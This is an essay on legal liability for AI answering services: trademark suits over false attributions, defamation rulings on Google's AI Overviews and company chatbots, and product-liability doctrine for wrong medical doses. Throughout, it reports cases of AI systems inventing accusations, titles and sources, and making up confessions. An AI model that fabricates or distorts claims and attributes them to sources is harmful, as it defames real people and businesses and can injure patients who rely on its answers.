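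The omission theory could apply too broadly, since every summary leaves something out. It is strongest when the user asked for an exact text, as in these examples, or when the omission changes the meaning, as it would with the kidney rule.

Britannica sued OpenAI on similar grounds on 13 March 2026. The law firm Reed Smith quotes the complaint's central claim, that users take such output to be "factually correct, complete, and authoritative" because they think Britannica produced or approved it. *The dictionaries are suing OpenAI for 'massive' copyright infringement* (Angelo, 2026) reports that ChatGPT reproduced the selection and order of quotations from an article about the duel between Hamilton and Burr, and added that Britannica had fact-checked the article. Britannica's editors may well have checked their article, but they had not checked ChatGPT's answer, and a reader could easily miss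 the difference.

OpenAI replied publicly that it trains on publicly available data and that this is fair use. That is a defence to the copyright claims but doesn't address the trademark claims. The court hasn't ruled on either, because Judge Stein put the case on hold on 21 April 2026 with both sides' agreement, according to the litigation tracker ChatGPT Is Eating the World.

Perplexity has answered the trademark theories in more detail in a parallel suit by the New York Times. Its *Consolidated Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant’s Motions to Dismiss* (2026) relies mainly on nominative fair use, a doctrine that lets a company use another company's name to identify that company's product, as long as it uses no more of the name than it needs and doesn't suggest sponsorship or endorsement. Perplexity argues that a small "nytimes" label with a link only tells the reader where the content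 came from.

They also argue that Perplexity doesn't use the newspaper's name to advertise its service, and that the complaint contains no example of invented text attributed to the *Times* itself. Its two examples involve sister publications. One is false praise for a product attributed to the review site Wirecutter, and the other is fabricated content attributed to the sports site The Athletic. Perplexity wants to see the full examples, partly to find out whether someone manipulated the system to get them. Law360's *The New York Times Company v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2025) reports that the publishers opposed the motion in May 2026.

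The fair-use defence is convincing when the answer is accurate, and it would probably also cover the misprint, where the service correctly reports what the handbook says. It is much weaker when the named publisher never wrote the text, as the most informative ruling so far shows. In that case, fourteen publishers, including Condé Nast, the *Guardian* and Forbes, sued the Canadian company Cohere. They alleged that when users switched retrieval off and asked for a particular article, Cohere's model often made up the whole text and presented it under the publisher's name.

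Judge McMahon (2025), in *Decision and Order Denying Defendant's Partial Motion to Dismiss*, called this "a classic passing-off claim". Cohere had argued that it used the names only to identify the articles users asked for. The publishers replied that by this logic anyone could use the Chanel name to identify handbags that Chanel didn't make, and the judge agreed. She also found it plausible that readers would be confused, especially since publishers had announced licensing deals with other AI companies. A publisher that licenses its texts to one AI company may therefore make another company's false attributions more believable.

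The judge decided only that the claims could proceed, and she left the final decision on fair use for later. The ruling also concerns text that the model invented without a source. It doesn't settle cases where a model retrieves a real article and distorts it, which is the more common problem for services with a curated source.

Trademark dilution is a less promising theory for most institutions. A court allowed the *New York Times* and other newspapers to pursue it against OpenAI and Microsoft, as Loeb & Loeb's *New York Times v. Microsoft Corp* (2025) reports. But in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Judge Stein (2025) let the publisher Ziff Davis pursue it for only one of seven names, Mashable. For the other six, including CNET and BabyCenter, the complaint described popular publications but didn't adequately allege that the names themselves were famous. The general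 public has to recognise the name, so the name of a medicines handbook that every nurse in the country knows would probably not qualify. The handbook's publisher would have to rely on false designation of origin, which doesn't require fame.

The oldest suit against Perplexity, by the publishers of the *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Post*, includes both theories, but neither has been tested. Loeb & Loeb's *Dow Jones & Company Inc. v. Perplexity AI Inc* (2025) explains that the court's August 2025 decision concerned whether the publishers could sue in New York. In March 2026, according to Law360's *Dow Jones & Company, Inc. et al v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, a judge refused to order Perplexity to hand over documents on how it measures its product's performance, which might have shown how often the invented text appears.

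These suits protect the owners of the names, and a reader who acted on an invented answer gets nothing from them. They could also create problems for institutions that run their own services. Britannica's case depends on the claim that readers who see its name beside an answer will believe Britannica approved it. If that is true of Perplexity's answers, it is at least as true of answers from a service that an institution has built, named after itself and sold on its reputation.

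## Whose statement the answer is in law

The person or company that an answer describes may also have a complaint. Suppose the medicines handbook reports that a regulator suspended manufacturer A for selling contaminated tablets, but the service tells a nurse that it was manufacturer B. B loses orders and wants compensation. The handbook's editors never wrote that about B, and the operator and the model provider will each deny that the statement was theirs.

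Many of the court decisions on this problem are in defamation cases, which concern false statements that damage a reputation. The claimant has to show who published the words, so the court usually has to decide whose statement the answer is.

### Publishers, distributors and people who repeat things

In English and American common law, anyone who communicates a statement to a third person publishes it. When a newspaper prints a reader's letter, both the newspaper and the reader publish it. People who repeat a defamatory statement are liable as if they had made it themselves, even if they name their source. If a newspaper writes "Smith says that Jones is a thief", the law treats the statement as true only if Jones is a thief, even if Smith did say so.

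This rule limits how much a supported citation protects an operator. If the handbook names the wrong manufacturer and the service repeats the mistake with a link, the sentence "According to the handbook, the regulator suspended B" is true, and the answer passes a support check. But the operator has published a false accusation against B, and so has the medical society. A nurse who forwards the answer to a colleague publishes it too.

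The most useful exception to this rule for legal databases protects fair and accurate reports of court proceedings and official acts. A service that summarises a judgment correctly can usually rely on this exception, but one that reverses the holding can't. American plaintiffs must also prove fault. A private person usually has to show at least carelessness. A public figure has to show "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

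Bookshops, newsagents and libraries have more protection than publishers. Nobody could expect these distributors to read everything they handle, so they are liable only if they knew or had reason to know that a text was defamatory. An answering service is like a distributor when it displays a handbook entry, but closer to a publisher when it writes a new paragraph from three entries.

Early internet companies didn't fit the categories well either. In 1991, a federal court in New York treated CompuServe as a distributor because it didn't review what appeared in its forums. In 1995, a New York state court treated Prodigy as a publisher because it removed some offensive posts. A company could therefore make itself liable by trying to keep its forums decent. Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which forbids courts to treat an online service as the publisher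 or speaker of "information provided by another information content provider". The law defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information.

American courts have read this protection broadly. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), an appeals court held that it applies even after the victim complains, which ended most distributor liability online. In *Blumenthal v. Drudge* (1998), a court applied it to a gossip column that America Online had paid for and promoted. An operator that licenses a journal's articles and shows them unchanged therefore has a strong defence. The journal has no defence under Section 230, because the articles are its own content.

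The protection ends where the service helps to create the unlawful content. Many courts ask whether the service contributed materially to what makes the content unlawful, a test from *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008). The judges explained that a website may correct a user's spelling or trim a message for length. But if it deletes the word "not" from a message saying that someone did not steal a work of art, it becomes responsible for the accusation. A model that drops a condition from a handbook entry makes a very similar change.

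*O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016) supports the opposite conclusion. Colin O'Kroley searched Google for his own name and found an extract from a list of Texas court cases. The extract joined the end of one entry, about indecency with a child, to the start of the next, which was his own unrelated case. The appeals court held that Section 230 protected Google, which had only shortened and displayed someone else's text. Of the precedents from before generative AI, this is the closest to the combined entries, although every word in the extract came from the source.

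### Google's overviews in Munich

German courts also distinguish between a person's own statements and other people's. Someone who damages a reputation by their own conduct is a direct *Störer* (roughly, an interferer), and someone who only helps to spread the damage is an indirect one. Germany's Federal Court of Justice treats search engines as indirect interferers. They have to act only after a specific complaint about an obvious violation, unless a reasonable average user would think they had adopted the content as their own.

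On 28 May 2026, Munich Regional Court I (LG München I, 2026) held that Google is directly responsible for its AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear above its search results. Two related publishing companies had brought the case. In January, a search for the name of their online shop with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested, produced an overview that began with "Yes". It said the shop was known for dubious practices, linked the publishers to businesses they had nothing to do with, and accused them of luring customers into subscriptions.

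The publishers complained by email on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they filled in. A search on 10 February still produced a similar text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information.

The judges gave two main reasons for treating the overview as Google's own statement. First, Google's software had presented the results in its own words and order, giving an answer, then a list of signs of the supposed scam, then advice on what to do. None of the linked pages had this structure. Second, and "above all", the overview made claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. The judges in effect carried out a support check, which the first listed source failed because it was a law firm's warning about a different business and didn't mention the publishers.

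Google argued that it only displays other people's information automatically and therefore has the limited duties of a search engine. The court replied that those limits exist because a search engine can't investigate the facts behind millions of strangers' pages. Checking an overview is easier, since Google can, without contacting anyone, compare its own text with the pages it used. The court also noted that people need search engines to find their way around the internet but can manage without overviews. At the hearing, Google said that liability would make AI in search impossible, but it offered no evidence for this.

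Google also argued that sensible users see the links, understand that the summary rests on other people's pages, and know not to trust AI blindly. The court accepted that this might be true, but the chance to disprove a statement by reading further doesn't normally excuse the party that made it. German courts already apply this principle to front-page headlines, because some people read nothing else. The judges added that overviews would be much less useful if readers had to check every link. The same point applies to any operator that advertises saved time and then tells users to verify everything.

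The judgment's strongest argument is that if Google had only a search engine's duties, nobody would have had to answer to the publishers for the accusation unless it was obviously false. The publishers could not have obtained an order against the linked websites, because those sites had never made the accusation, which first appeared in the overview. Manufacturer B would be in the same position if only the medical society could be liable for the service's errors about the manufacturer.

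The court said an operator's duty to check might begin only with a complaint, but it didn't have to decide this because Google had received one. The order is only a preliminary injunction, under which Google must stop or face fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. It doesn't award damages, and German law doesn't require fault for such an order.

Google did have sources for part of the overview, namely customer reviews that complained of unjustified reminders and poor service. The court held that Google had adopted these complaints as its own by rewording them. Because the complaints were seriously damaging, Google had to prove that they were true, and reviews by unknown people weren't enough. This suggests that even a faithful paraphrase of a curated source can be the operator's own statement, though the operator would have better evidence than Google had. If the handbook reports a suspension,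 its editors can probably produce the regulator's notice.

The publishers won only in part. The court refused to prohibit a claim that they worked with a debt collection agency, because the claim wasn't damaging enough to shift the burden of proof to Google and the publishers hadn't shown that it was false.

Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, remarks that the court's theory of liability was unusual, although the falsehood was ordinary. The theory could still be overturned, because the judgment isn't final and Google said it would appeal, as Connor reported for the broadcaster DW. In a statement quoted in The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable for AI-generated search overview*, the company said the case was about "specific and narrow errors" rather than how overviews work in general. That description fits the claims that were in no source,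 but not the reworded reviews.

### The opposite view in Berlin

Four days later, a court in Berlin decided another case about Google's summaries and came close to the opposite view. In LG Berlin II (2026), a perfume company said that Google's answers infringed its trademarks by listing cheap imitations of its perfumes. When users asked for "scent twins" of a famous brand, Google's overviews and its chatbot-like AI Mode named sellers of imitations and linked to their websites.

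Under EU trademark law, the company had to show that Google itself used the trademarks. Such use requires active conduct, control over the use, and use in Google's own commercial communication. The court found that Google had only created the technical conditions for presenting other people's content. It said a reasonably attentive user understands that an overview is a new format for search results and doesn't expect Google to write its own content. Google also didn't control which perfumes the answers named, since that depended on what other people had published.

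Two differences explain much of the gap between the rulings, and one is the area of law. A newspaper that mentions a perfume in an article is making its own statement, but it isn't using the trademark to sell anything. The Berlin court could have decided that the overviews were Google's own texts and still dismissed the trademark claim.

The facts also differed. The websites that Google summarised did compare the imitations with the originals, so Google had third-party content to present, whereas the most damaging claims in the Munich case had no source. The perfume company had also made clear that its case did not depend on Google's failure to act after a complaint, while the Munich publishers had complained without success.

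These differences don't fully resolve the conflict. The Berlin judges said that Google doesn't adopt the content of its summaries or visibly take responsibility for it, while the Munich judges reached the opposite conclusion on almost exactly the same question. The courts also disagree about control. The Munich court held Google responsible because only Google could influence the AI and its algorithms, but the Berlin court found that the same algorithms gave Google no decisive influence on the content.

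The Munich view of control fits these systems better, because the operator chooses how to split the texts, how to rank them and what instructions to give the model, and each choice can change an answer. The Berlin view of what users believe is more convincing, as long as the summary is accurate. A reader who takes an overview for a digest of other people's pages is right if it matches those pages. If it doesn't, the reader is mistaken, and it would be odd to let Google benefit from that mistake. An accurate summary of a false source might therefore be Google's statement in Munich but not in Berlin, and neither court binds the other.

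Three earlier German rulings offer limited guidance. In 2024, the regional court in Kiel held a business information portal directly responsible after its software had matched an official register notice to the wrong company. The register was a curated source, and the software introduced the error when processing it. In September 2025, the regional court in Hamburg issued an injunction against Elon Musk's company xAI because its chatbot Grok had falsely posted that the campaign group Campact received public money. The court treated the post on Grok's account as xAI's own statement. The same month, the regional court in Frankfurt rejected a doctors' association's complaint about a Google overview on penis-lengthening surgery. The court found that the overview, read as a whole, wasn't false, but accepted that a false overview might be an abuse of Google's market power.

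### Chatbots that speak for their operator

An organisation that puts a chatbot on its own website has a weaker case for calling the answers someone else's. The clearest German decision concerns the cosmetic clinic company Aesthetify. In April 2025, the company's chatbot said that its two managing directors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. They were doctors but had never completed specialist training. In two further answers, the chatbot gave them specialist titles that don't exist. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued, and on 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled in its favour.

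The clinic said a contractor had built the chatbot and given it only the clinic's website texts and frequently asked questions. The association couldn't confirm this, but both sides agreed that those texts contained no false claims about the directors' qualifications. But the website had at some point advertised that doctors employed at the clinic held such titles. The chatbot may have attributed the employees' qualifications to the directors, much as the handbook service might confuse two manufacturers. That would explain only the first answer, since nobody holds the invented titles.

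The case arose under unfair competition law, so the court had to decide whether the answers were the clinic's own commercial conduct. The clinic argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, that no human had decided on the answers, and that nobody could tell what had caused the error. The court regarded the chatbot as a technical tool under the clinic's control. After the complaint, the clinic had the chatbot instructed to answer neutrally when a question contained the German word for "specialist", and added a filter that suppressed the word in its answers. The false claims stopped, and the court concluded from this that the clinic could control what the chatbot said.

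A filter for one word proves less than the court suggests. It shows that an operator can stop an error it knows about, not that the operator could have found the error beforehand, and a medicines handbook contains far too much for anyone to filter word by word. But an order to stop doesn't require proof that the clinic should have foreseen the mistake, whereas a claim for damages might.

The clinic also argued that the public knows chatbots make mistakes and would look at the doctors' correct profiles anyway, but the court granted the claim in full. The court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the judgment was not yet final in June.

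DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) compares this ruling with a Canadian one, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It told him he could claim the reduction within 90 days of buying the ticket, but it also linked to a page on the airline's website that correctly explained that the airline gave no refunds after the journey. Moffatt travelled at full price and applied for the reduction, which the airline refused.

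Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from the chatbot. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether on a page or from a chatbot, and that Moffatt had no reason to think one part of the site more reliable than another. It awarded him about C$650 in damages for negligent misrepresentation, plus interest and fees.

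Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how its chatbot worked, so the decision doesn't show which texts the chatbot drew on. The conversation took place in November 2022, and the chatbot was probably older technology than today's language models. The ruling comes from a small-claims tribunal and doesn't bind other courts. Its reasoning still applies well to an institution whose chatbot and official pages disagree, and a link to the correct page didn't help Air Canada.

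In both cases, the chatbot gave wrong information about its operator's own business, although the operator had published the correct information. A medical society whose service answers from its own handbook is in nearly the same position. A company such as OpenEvidence, which answers from other publishers' articles, is more like Google and can at least argue that it is reporting what others wrote.

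### The American cases

American courts have handled several defamation suits over AI answers without settling whose statements the answers are. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint and gave it a link it couldn't open. ChatGPT made up a summary in which the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement, though the real complaint had nothing to do with him. The journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT can be wrong, soon established that the accusation was false, and never published it.

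A Georgia court decided for OpenAI in May 2025. It held that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the summary as fact, and that the journalist had not believed it. Walters also failed to prove fault or damage. The court accepted the argument that users know AI makes mistakes, which the Munich court rejected. The rulings differ partly because the Georgia court had evidence about one reader who had seen warnings and checked the claim, while the Munich court considered the average person glancing at a search page. The Munich court also found nothing in the overview's text to suggest that it might be unreliable.

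Disclaimers have been less useful to Google so far. In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), a Delaware judge refused to dismiss a suit by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck. He lists 22 false statements that Google's AI tools made between August and October 2025, including that he had been accused of rape and had a criminal record, and he says the tools also invented sources for their claims. Google replied that its products carry warnings, but the complaint didn't mention any, and the judge declined to consider them without evidence of who had seen which warnings.

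The judge applied Delaware's low standard, under which a complaint survives at this stage if success is possible. Starbuck says Google's AI admitted to spreading false claims about him to 2,843,917 users and to having a deliberate bias against people like him. Language models readily make up such confessions. The judge called the theory sensational but would not rule out, before the parties had exchanged evidence, that the confessions were accurate. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses this unusual attempt to prove actual malice by using a chatbot's statements against its maker.

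Starbuck's letters to Google may be more important than his other evidence. He wrote to its legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before all 22 statements. A program has no state of mind, so a public figure has to show that a responsible person at the company knew of the falsehood or recklessly ignored it. A specific complaint that reaches the right person could supply that knowledge. The contents of Starbuck's letters aren't yet in the court record, and they may not have covered the same claims.

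For the purposes of its motion, Google assumed that AI output can be defamatory, and Adams expressly took no position on that question. In the motion, Google argued only that Starbuck hadn't adequately alleged damage, publication to others or actual malice, and did not invoke Section 230.

Two other suits involve services more like those that answer from sources. In *Battle v. Microsoft*, the aerospace educator Jeffery Battle complained that Bing had merged his biography with that of Jeffrey Battle, who was convicted of conspiring to wage war against the United States. The combination could be defamatory even if each biography was accurate. The case went to arbitration in 2024, so it produced no public ruling on the question.

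In *LTL LED v. Google*, a Minnesota solar company that trades as Wolf River Electric sued Google in 2025 over an overview that said the state's attorney general was suing the company for deceptive sales practices. The company says there was no such lawsuit and the pages Google cited didn't report one. The facts are nearly the same as in the Munich case. The parties first argued over whether a state or federal court should hear the suit, which has no bearing on whose statement the overview was.

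### What Section 230 might protect

No American appeals court appears to have decided whether Section 230 covers text written by a language model. The best argument that it does is that when the information comes from a web page or a licensed article, another party provided it and the operator's software merely shortened it, as in *O'Kroley*. The argument against is that the model composes new sentences, and a company that is even partly responsible for creating information counts as its provider. In remarks that don't bind any court, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at a 2023 Supreme Court hearing that AI-generated content might fall outside the protection, and Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the provision decades earlier, have said that it shouldn't cover generative AI.

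The *Roommates.com* test can be read as a sensible middle position, under which Section 230 would protect an accurate summary but not an invented or distorted one. If the handbook contains a false accusation against B and the service summarises it accurately, the accusation comes from the handbook, and the operator has added nothing that makes it unlawful. If the handbook's accusation is against A and the service names B instead, the service's error created the defamatory claim.

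An operator might still try to avoid responsibility by arguing that the model provider is the "other" party that supplied the information. This argument looks weak for a service built on a curated source, because the operator selected the passages and wrote the instructions, so it is probably responsible for the answer at least "in part". The model provider might be responsible too, as the definition allows for more than one provider.

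Even a valid Section 230 defence may now take longer to succeed. In August 2026, in a case about social media, the federal appeals court for the western states ruled that the provision is a defence against liability, not an immunity from being sued. Masnick and Beadon object in *Section 230* that the provision's main value was to end weak cases as early as possible. A small publisher with a good defence could still face high legal costs before it wins.

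### Accurate and inaccurate answers

The tests give different results depending on whether the service reported its source correctly.

| Test | The handbook wrongly accuses B, and the service repeats it | The handbook accuses A, and the service names B |
|---|---|---|
| Common-law repetition rule | Both the society and the operator published the accusation | Only the operator published it |
| Distributor rule | An operator that shows the entry unchanged is liable if it knew or should have known | Doesn't fit, because no other publisher wrote the accusation |
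| Section 230 | Protects an independent operator that quotes the entry, and possibly one that summarises it | Probably no protection |
| The Munich ruling | The operator's own statement if the service reworded the entry | The operator's own statement |
| The Berlin ruling, if its reasoning extends beyond trademarks | The society's statement | Unclear, because the Berlin summaries matched their sources |
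| The Hamm and Air Canada rulings | The operator's own statement if the service speaks for the operator | The operator's own statement |

Most of the tests in the right-hand column point to the operator, with good reason, because only the operator both offered the answer to the public and could have compared it with the entry. The society published a correct text about A and has done nothing to B, unless it also runs the service.

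The law is unsettled for the cases in the left-hand column. An independent operator would be safest displaying the handbook's exact words, since the Munich court relied on Google's rewording and Section 230 clearly covers quotations from others. A society that runs the service itself gains nothing from quoting exactly, because the quoted words are its own and it would be a publisher of the accusation either way.

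None of the courts asked whether the cited passage had influenced the answer. The Munich judges compared the overview with the linked pages, which is usually enough for defamation because the harm to B is the same wherever the model got the accusation. Influence could matter under Section 230, which protects information that another party "provided". Suppose a model accused B from memory and then added a post-rationalised citation, linking to a handbook entry that happened to make the same mistake. The operator might have no defence, because the handbook supported the accusation but didn't provide it.

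## When a publisher is liable for wrong information

Manufacturer B can sue for defamation because the answer falsely accused it. A patient who swallows 100 mg of a medicine because a nurse believed the answer needs a different claim, such as negligence or strict product liability. For negligence, the patient has to prove that somebody was careless. Under strict product liability, the maker of a defective product pays for the injuries it causes, even if the maker was careful. Courts have long protected publishers from strict liability for what they print, and American courts usually protect them from negligence claims too.

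### The mushroom book and the horseradish remedy

In 1988, two mushroom enthusiasts relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat. Both became critically ill and needed liver transplants. They sued the American publisher, Putnam, alleging that the book was misleading about how to identify the deadliest species. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for Putnam without a trial.

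On product liability, the court distinguished a book's paper and print, which may be a product, from its ideas, which are not. The judges accepted that strict liability can also discourage innovation in physical goods, but they found that less disturbing than authors keeping useful ideas to themselves. The plaintiffs proposed limiting strict liability to books that teach dangerous physical activities. The court thought this limit would be hard to maintain because so many ideas are linked to action.

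On negligence, the court held that publishers have no duty to investigate whether their books are accurate. Putnam didn't have to print a warning either, since it would have had to check the text to know what to warn about. Other courts had already rejected similar claims, including one by a nursing student who was hurt after trying a constipation remedy from a nursing textbook.

A medical society can't be sure of the same protection. Putnam bought finished copies of the encyclopedia from a British publisher and neither wrote nor edited it. The society writes its own handbook and uses its editors' checks as a selling point. The Ninth Circuit noted that a publisher may take on the burden of checking, and gave the *Good Housekeeping* seal as an example. A patient's lawyer would quote the society's advertising to argue that it had taken on that burden.

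The leading European case involved an error much like the handbook's misprint. On 31 December 2016, an Austrian newspaper advised readers with rheumatic pain to apply grated horseradish for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. One reader left it on her ankle for about three hours and had a toxic skin reaction that caused severe pain. In its *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice was a service and the newspaper was only its medium. A product is defective because of its own characteristics, and the advice was about horseradish, not the newspaper. Strict liability therefore didn't apply to the publisher, the printer or the author.

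The reader could still try to prove fault under Austrian law, so the European rule protects publishers less than *Winter* does.

Before the ruling, an article on Mondaq set out the case against this result. On this view, people buy books, newspapers and maps for their contents, not the paper, so a harmful dose of an ingredient in a recipe should have the same consequences as one in a ready-made product. *Product Liability for Information products*, a scholarly note on the judgment, accepts the result but not all of the court's arguments.

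A manufacturer is strictly liable if its factory puts 100 mg into a 10 mg tablet, but the society isn't strictly liable if a misprint in its handbook leads a nurse to give ten tablets, even though the patient gets the same dose. A defender of the rule could reply that a nurse or pharmacist may question a printed dose, while nobody can see the extra medicine inside a tablet. That reply is weaker the more a service encourages nurses to act without reading further.

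### Charts that count as products

American courts have made one important exception, for charts sold by the company Jeppesen that pilots use to land by instruments. Jeppesen turns the landing procedures published by the US aviation regulator into diagrams, much as an answering service turns a handbook entry into a new form. In several cases, courts treated these charts as products, and the errors in three of those cases closely resemble the handbook errors.

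*Aetna v. Jeppesen* (1981) concerned an airliner that crashed near Las Vegas. Every word and figure on the chart was correct, but it showed the approach from above and from the side in two drawings of the same size, one covering 15 miles and the other only 3, so a pilot could easily misjudge the descent. The answer that combined two entries was also misleading even though each part was accurate. In *Fluor v. Jeppesen* (1985), the chart left out the highest ground near the airport, which is the same kind of omission as the dropped kidney rule.

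In *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), Jeppesen had faithfully reproduced a government procedure that contained an error. An appeals court still upheld Jeppesen's liability because the company had converted the text into its own graphic product. By that reasoning, an operator could be liable for repeating the handbook's misprint.

The plaintiffs in *Winter* argued that a mushroom guide is like an aeronautical chart, since both depict nature and people use both in dangerous activities. The Ninth Circuit disagreed, calling charts "highly technical tools" and comparing them to a compass, and the mushroom guide to a book on how to use one. A compass can injure someone by leading them the wrong way. The court added in passing that software which fails to produce the result it was designed for might also count as a product.

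The distinction makes most sense if it depends on how people use a publication. A pilot flying in cloud has to act on the chart and can't weigh it as a reader weighs the argument in a book. By this test, a nurse who asks an AI system for a dose is using a tool. The mushroom pickers arguably were too, which suggests that the court based the distinction more on the form of the work than on its use.

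People now use software for some of what they once looked up in encyclopedias. Public Citizen's *Mushrooming Risk* (2024) reports that people have been hospitalized after relying solely on AI to identify wild mushrooms. In the western states, they would have no claim against the publisher of a book with the same mistake, but the court's remark about software gives them an argument against an app's maker.

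### Careless advice

English law took a different route to liability for wrong information. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller*, decided in 1963, an advertising agency wanted to know whether a client could pay its bills. The client's bank replied that the client was good for its ordinary business, but gave this opinion "without responsibility". The client failed, and the agency lost about £17,000. The House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled for the bank because of that disclaimer. But it also held that careless statements can create liability if there is a special relationship between the parties. Roughly, such a relationship exists when the person asking reasonably relies on the other's skill or judgement, and the person answering knows or ought to know this and accepts responsibility for the answer.

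The requirement exists because any number of strangers may act on a careless publication, whereas a careless driver can hit only so many people. In 1951, the English judge Alfred Denning argued that an expert who charts the sea isn't liable to readers for careless mistakes in a published work, because the expert has no particular transaction in mind. American courts later held Jeppesen liable for its air charts, though under product liability law. In *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), the House of Lords confirmed the English approach, holding that a company's auditors owed no duty to investors who relied on the published accounts to buy shares.

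The printed handbook is a published work of this kind. The service is more like an adviser, because the nurse describes one patient and gets a reply about that patient. The Canadian tribunal in the Air Canada case found that the airline owed its customer a duty of care for what the chatbot told him. Nobody at the operator knows about the nurse or her question, but the operator knows that nurses use the service to choose doses and designed it for that purpose. This knowledge is far more specific than the auditors' knowledge of possible investors, and it would probably be enough to create a duty of care.

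*Hedley Byrne* is mainly about lost money, but courts recognise a duty more readily when careless information causes bodily injury. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of American law that many courts follow, extends this duty to third parties whom the speaker should expect to be put in danger. This matters here because the patient is hurt when the nurse relies on the answer.

The patient must then prove carelessness. A well-known test comes from the American judge Learned Hand, under which leaving out a precaution is negligent if

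B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of that harm. Suppose that comparing each answer with the whole handbook entry costs 2 cents and prevents one injury per million answers, with an average loss of $100,000. Then P × L is 10 cents, so an operator that skips the check is negligent. Having a pharmacist read every answer might prevent one more injury per million, but at $5 an answer the law wouldn't require it. Strict liability would make the operator pay for that second injury as well.

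### Where an answering service falls

A lawyer could compare an answering service to a book, a chart, an adviser or ordinary software. The table shows whether each comparison would probably make an independent operator liable to an injured patient.

| Comparison | The misprint | The dropped condition | The combined entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book | No strict liability, and in the US usually no negligence claim | The same | The same |
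| Chart | Yes, as in *Brocklesby* | Yes, as in *Fluor* | Probably, as in *Aetna* |
| Adviser | Only if a careful operator would have caught 100 mg | Probably, since the question mentioned the patient's kidneys | Probably, if a reasonable check would have found the interaction |
| Software | Disputed, because the software reported the entry correctly | Probably | Probably |

The argument for treating the answer like a book is that the nurse reads it and decides for herself what to do. If every false sentence could lead to strict liability, operators might refuse medical questions, including the many they would have answered well. But part of the reasoning in *Winter* doesn't apply here. The court wanted to protect people who share their thoughts, and no author wrote the answer. It also refused to make publishers investigate the facts behind every book, whereas an operator can check most answers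 against a text it already has.

In *Saloomey v. Jeppesen* (1983), another appeals court called the charts products because Jeppesen mass-produced them, and contrasted them with data supplied under individually tailored arrangements, such as an architect's plans. That distinction is hard to apply to the service, because it writes a tailored answer for each nurse but the operator sells the same system to thousands of them. A court will see something like professional advice if it looks at the answer, and a product if it looks at the system.

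Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, whose app lets people talk with invented characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, allowed Garcia's product liability claims to proceed so far as they concerned defects in the app, such as missing age checks, rather than ideas or expression in it. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before the ruling was tested at trial or on appeal.

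This line is hard to apply to an answering service. In the dropped-condition case, the patient can blame a defect in the software, whose design split the kidney rule from the dose. The operator will reply that the patient is really objecting to what a sentence said. The patient's argument seems better, because the sentence would have been complete if the software had kept the entry together. In the misprint case, the patient can complain only about the words, unless the service should have checked for extreme doses. Much therefore depends on finding which step failed, and this is difficult even for researchers with full access to a system.

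### The new European directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (Directive 2024/2853) replaces the 1985 law that the judges applied in *Krone*. It now expressly counts software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. But its introduction, which guides courts in interpreting the directive, keeps the old rule for content: "Information is not, however, to be considered a product". This excludes the contents of media files and e-books.

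A generated answer is information that software produces, so both rules seem to apply. An operator can argue that a wrong dose is information, whether it appears in an e-book or a chat window. It can also argue that the directive doesn't cover services as such, and that the court in *Krone* classed health advice as a service.

The patient can reply that the product is the system rather than the sentence it produces. Unlike an e-book's text, an answer doesn't exist until the software runs, and the directive mentions that software can cause damage "through its execution". The directive also states that a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm that behaviour causes. *Krone* may even help the patient, because horseradish advice was not a characteristic of the newspaper as an object, whereas answering questions is the whole function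 of an answering service.

Commentators on the directive have mostly concentrated on the system. In *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026), Januschewsky, an Austrian software developer, writes that anyone who sells an app or AI tool will be liable for its faults, just as a kettle maker is for a faulty kettle. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) applies the rules to companies that sell AI agents under their own brands. The patient's reading seems more natural where the software created the error, as with the dropped condition and the combined entries, but the Court of Justice has not ruled on the point.

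Even if the system is a product, one wrong answer doesn't prove that it is defective. Under the directive, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect, considering its presentation, foreseeable use and the needs of its users. People can expect more safety from a service sold to nurses for choosing doses than from a general chatbot. Warnings alone can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

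Several rules would help an injured patient prove the case. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the operator to disclose relevant evidence and must presume a defect if the operator fails to comply. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient may only have to show that a defect is likely. The patient doesn't have to explain how the AI system works internally. The operator can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect even with the most advanced knowledge available. That defence would be hard to use for dropped conditions because researchers have described and measured them in detail.

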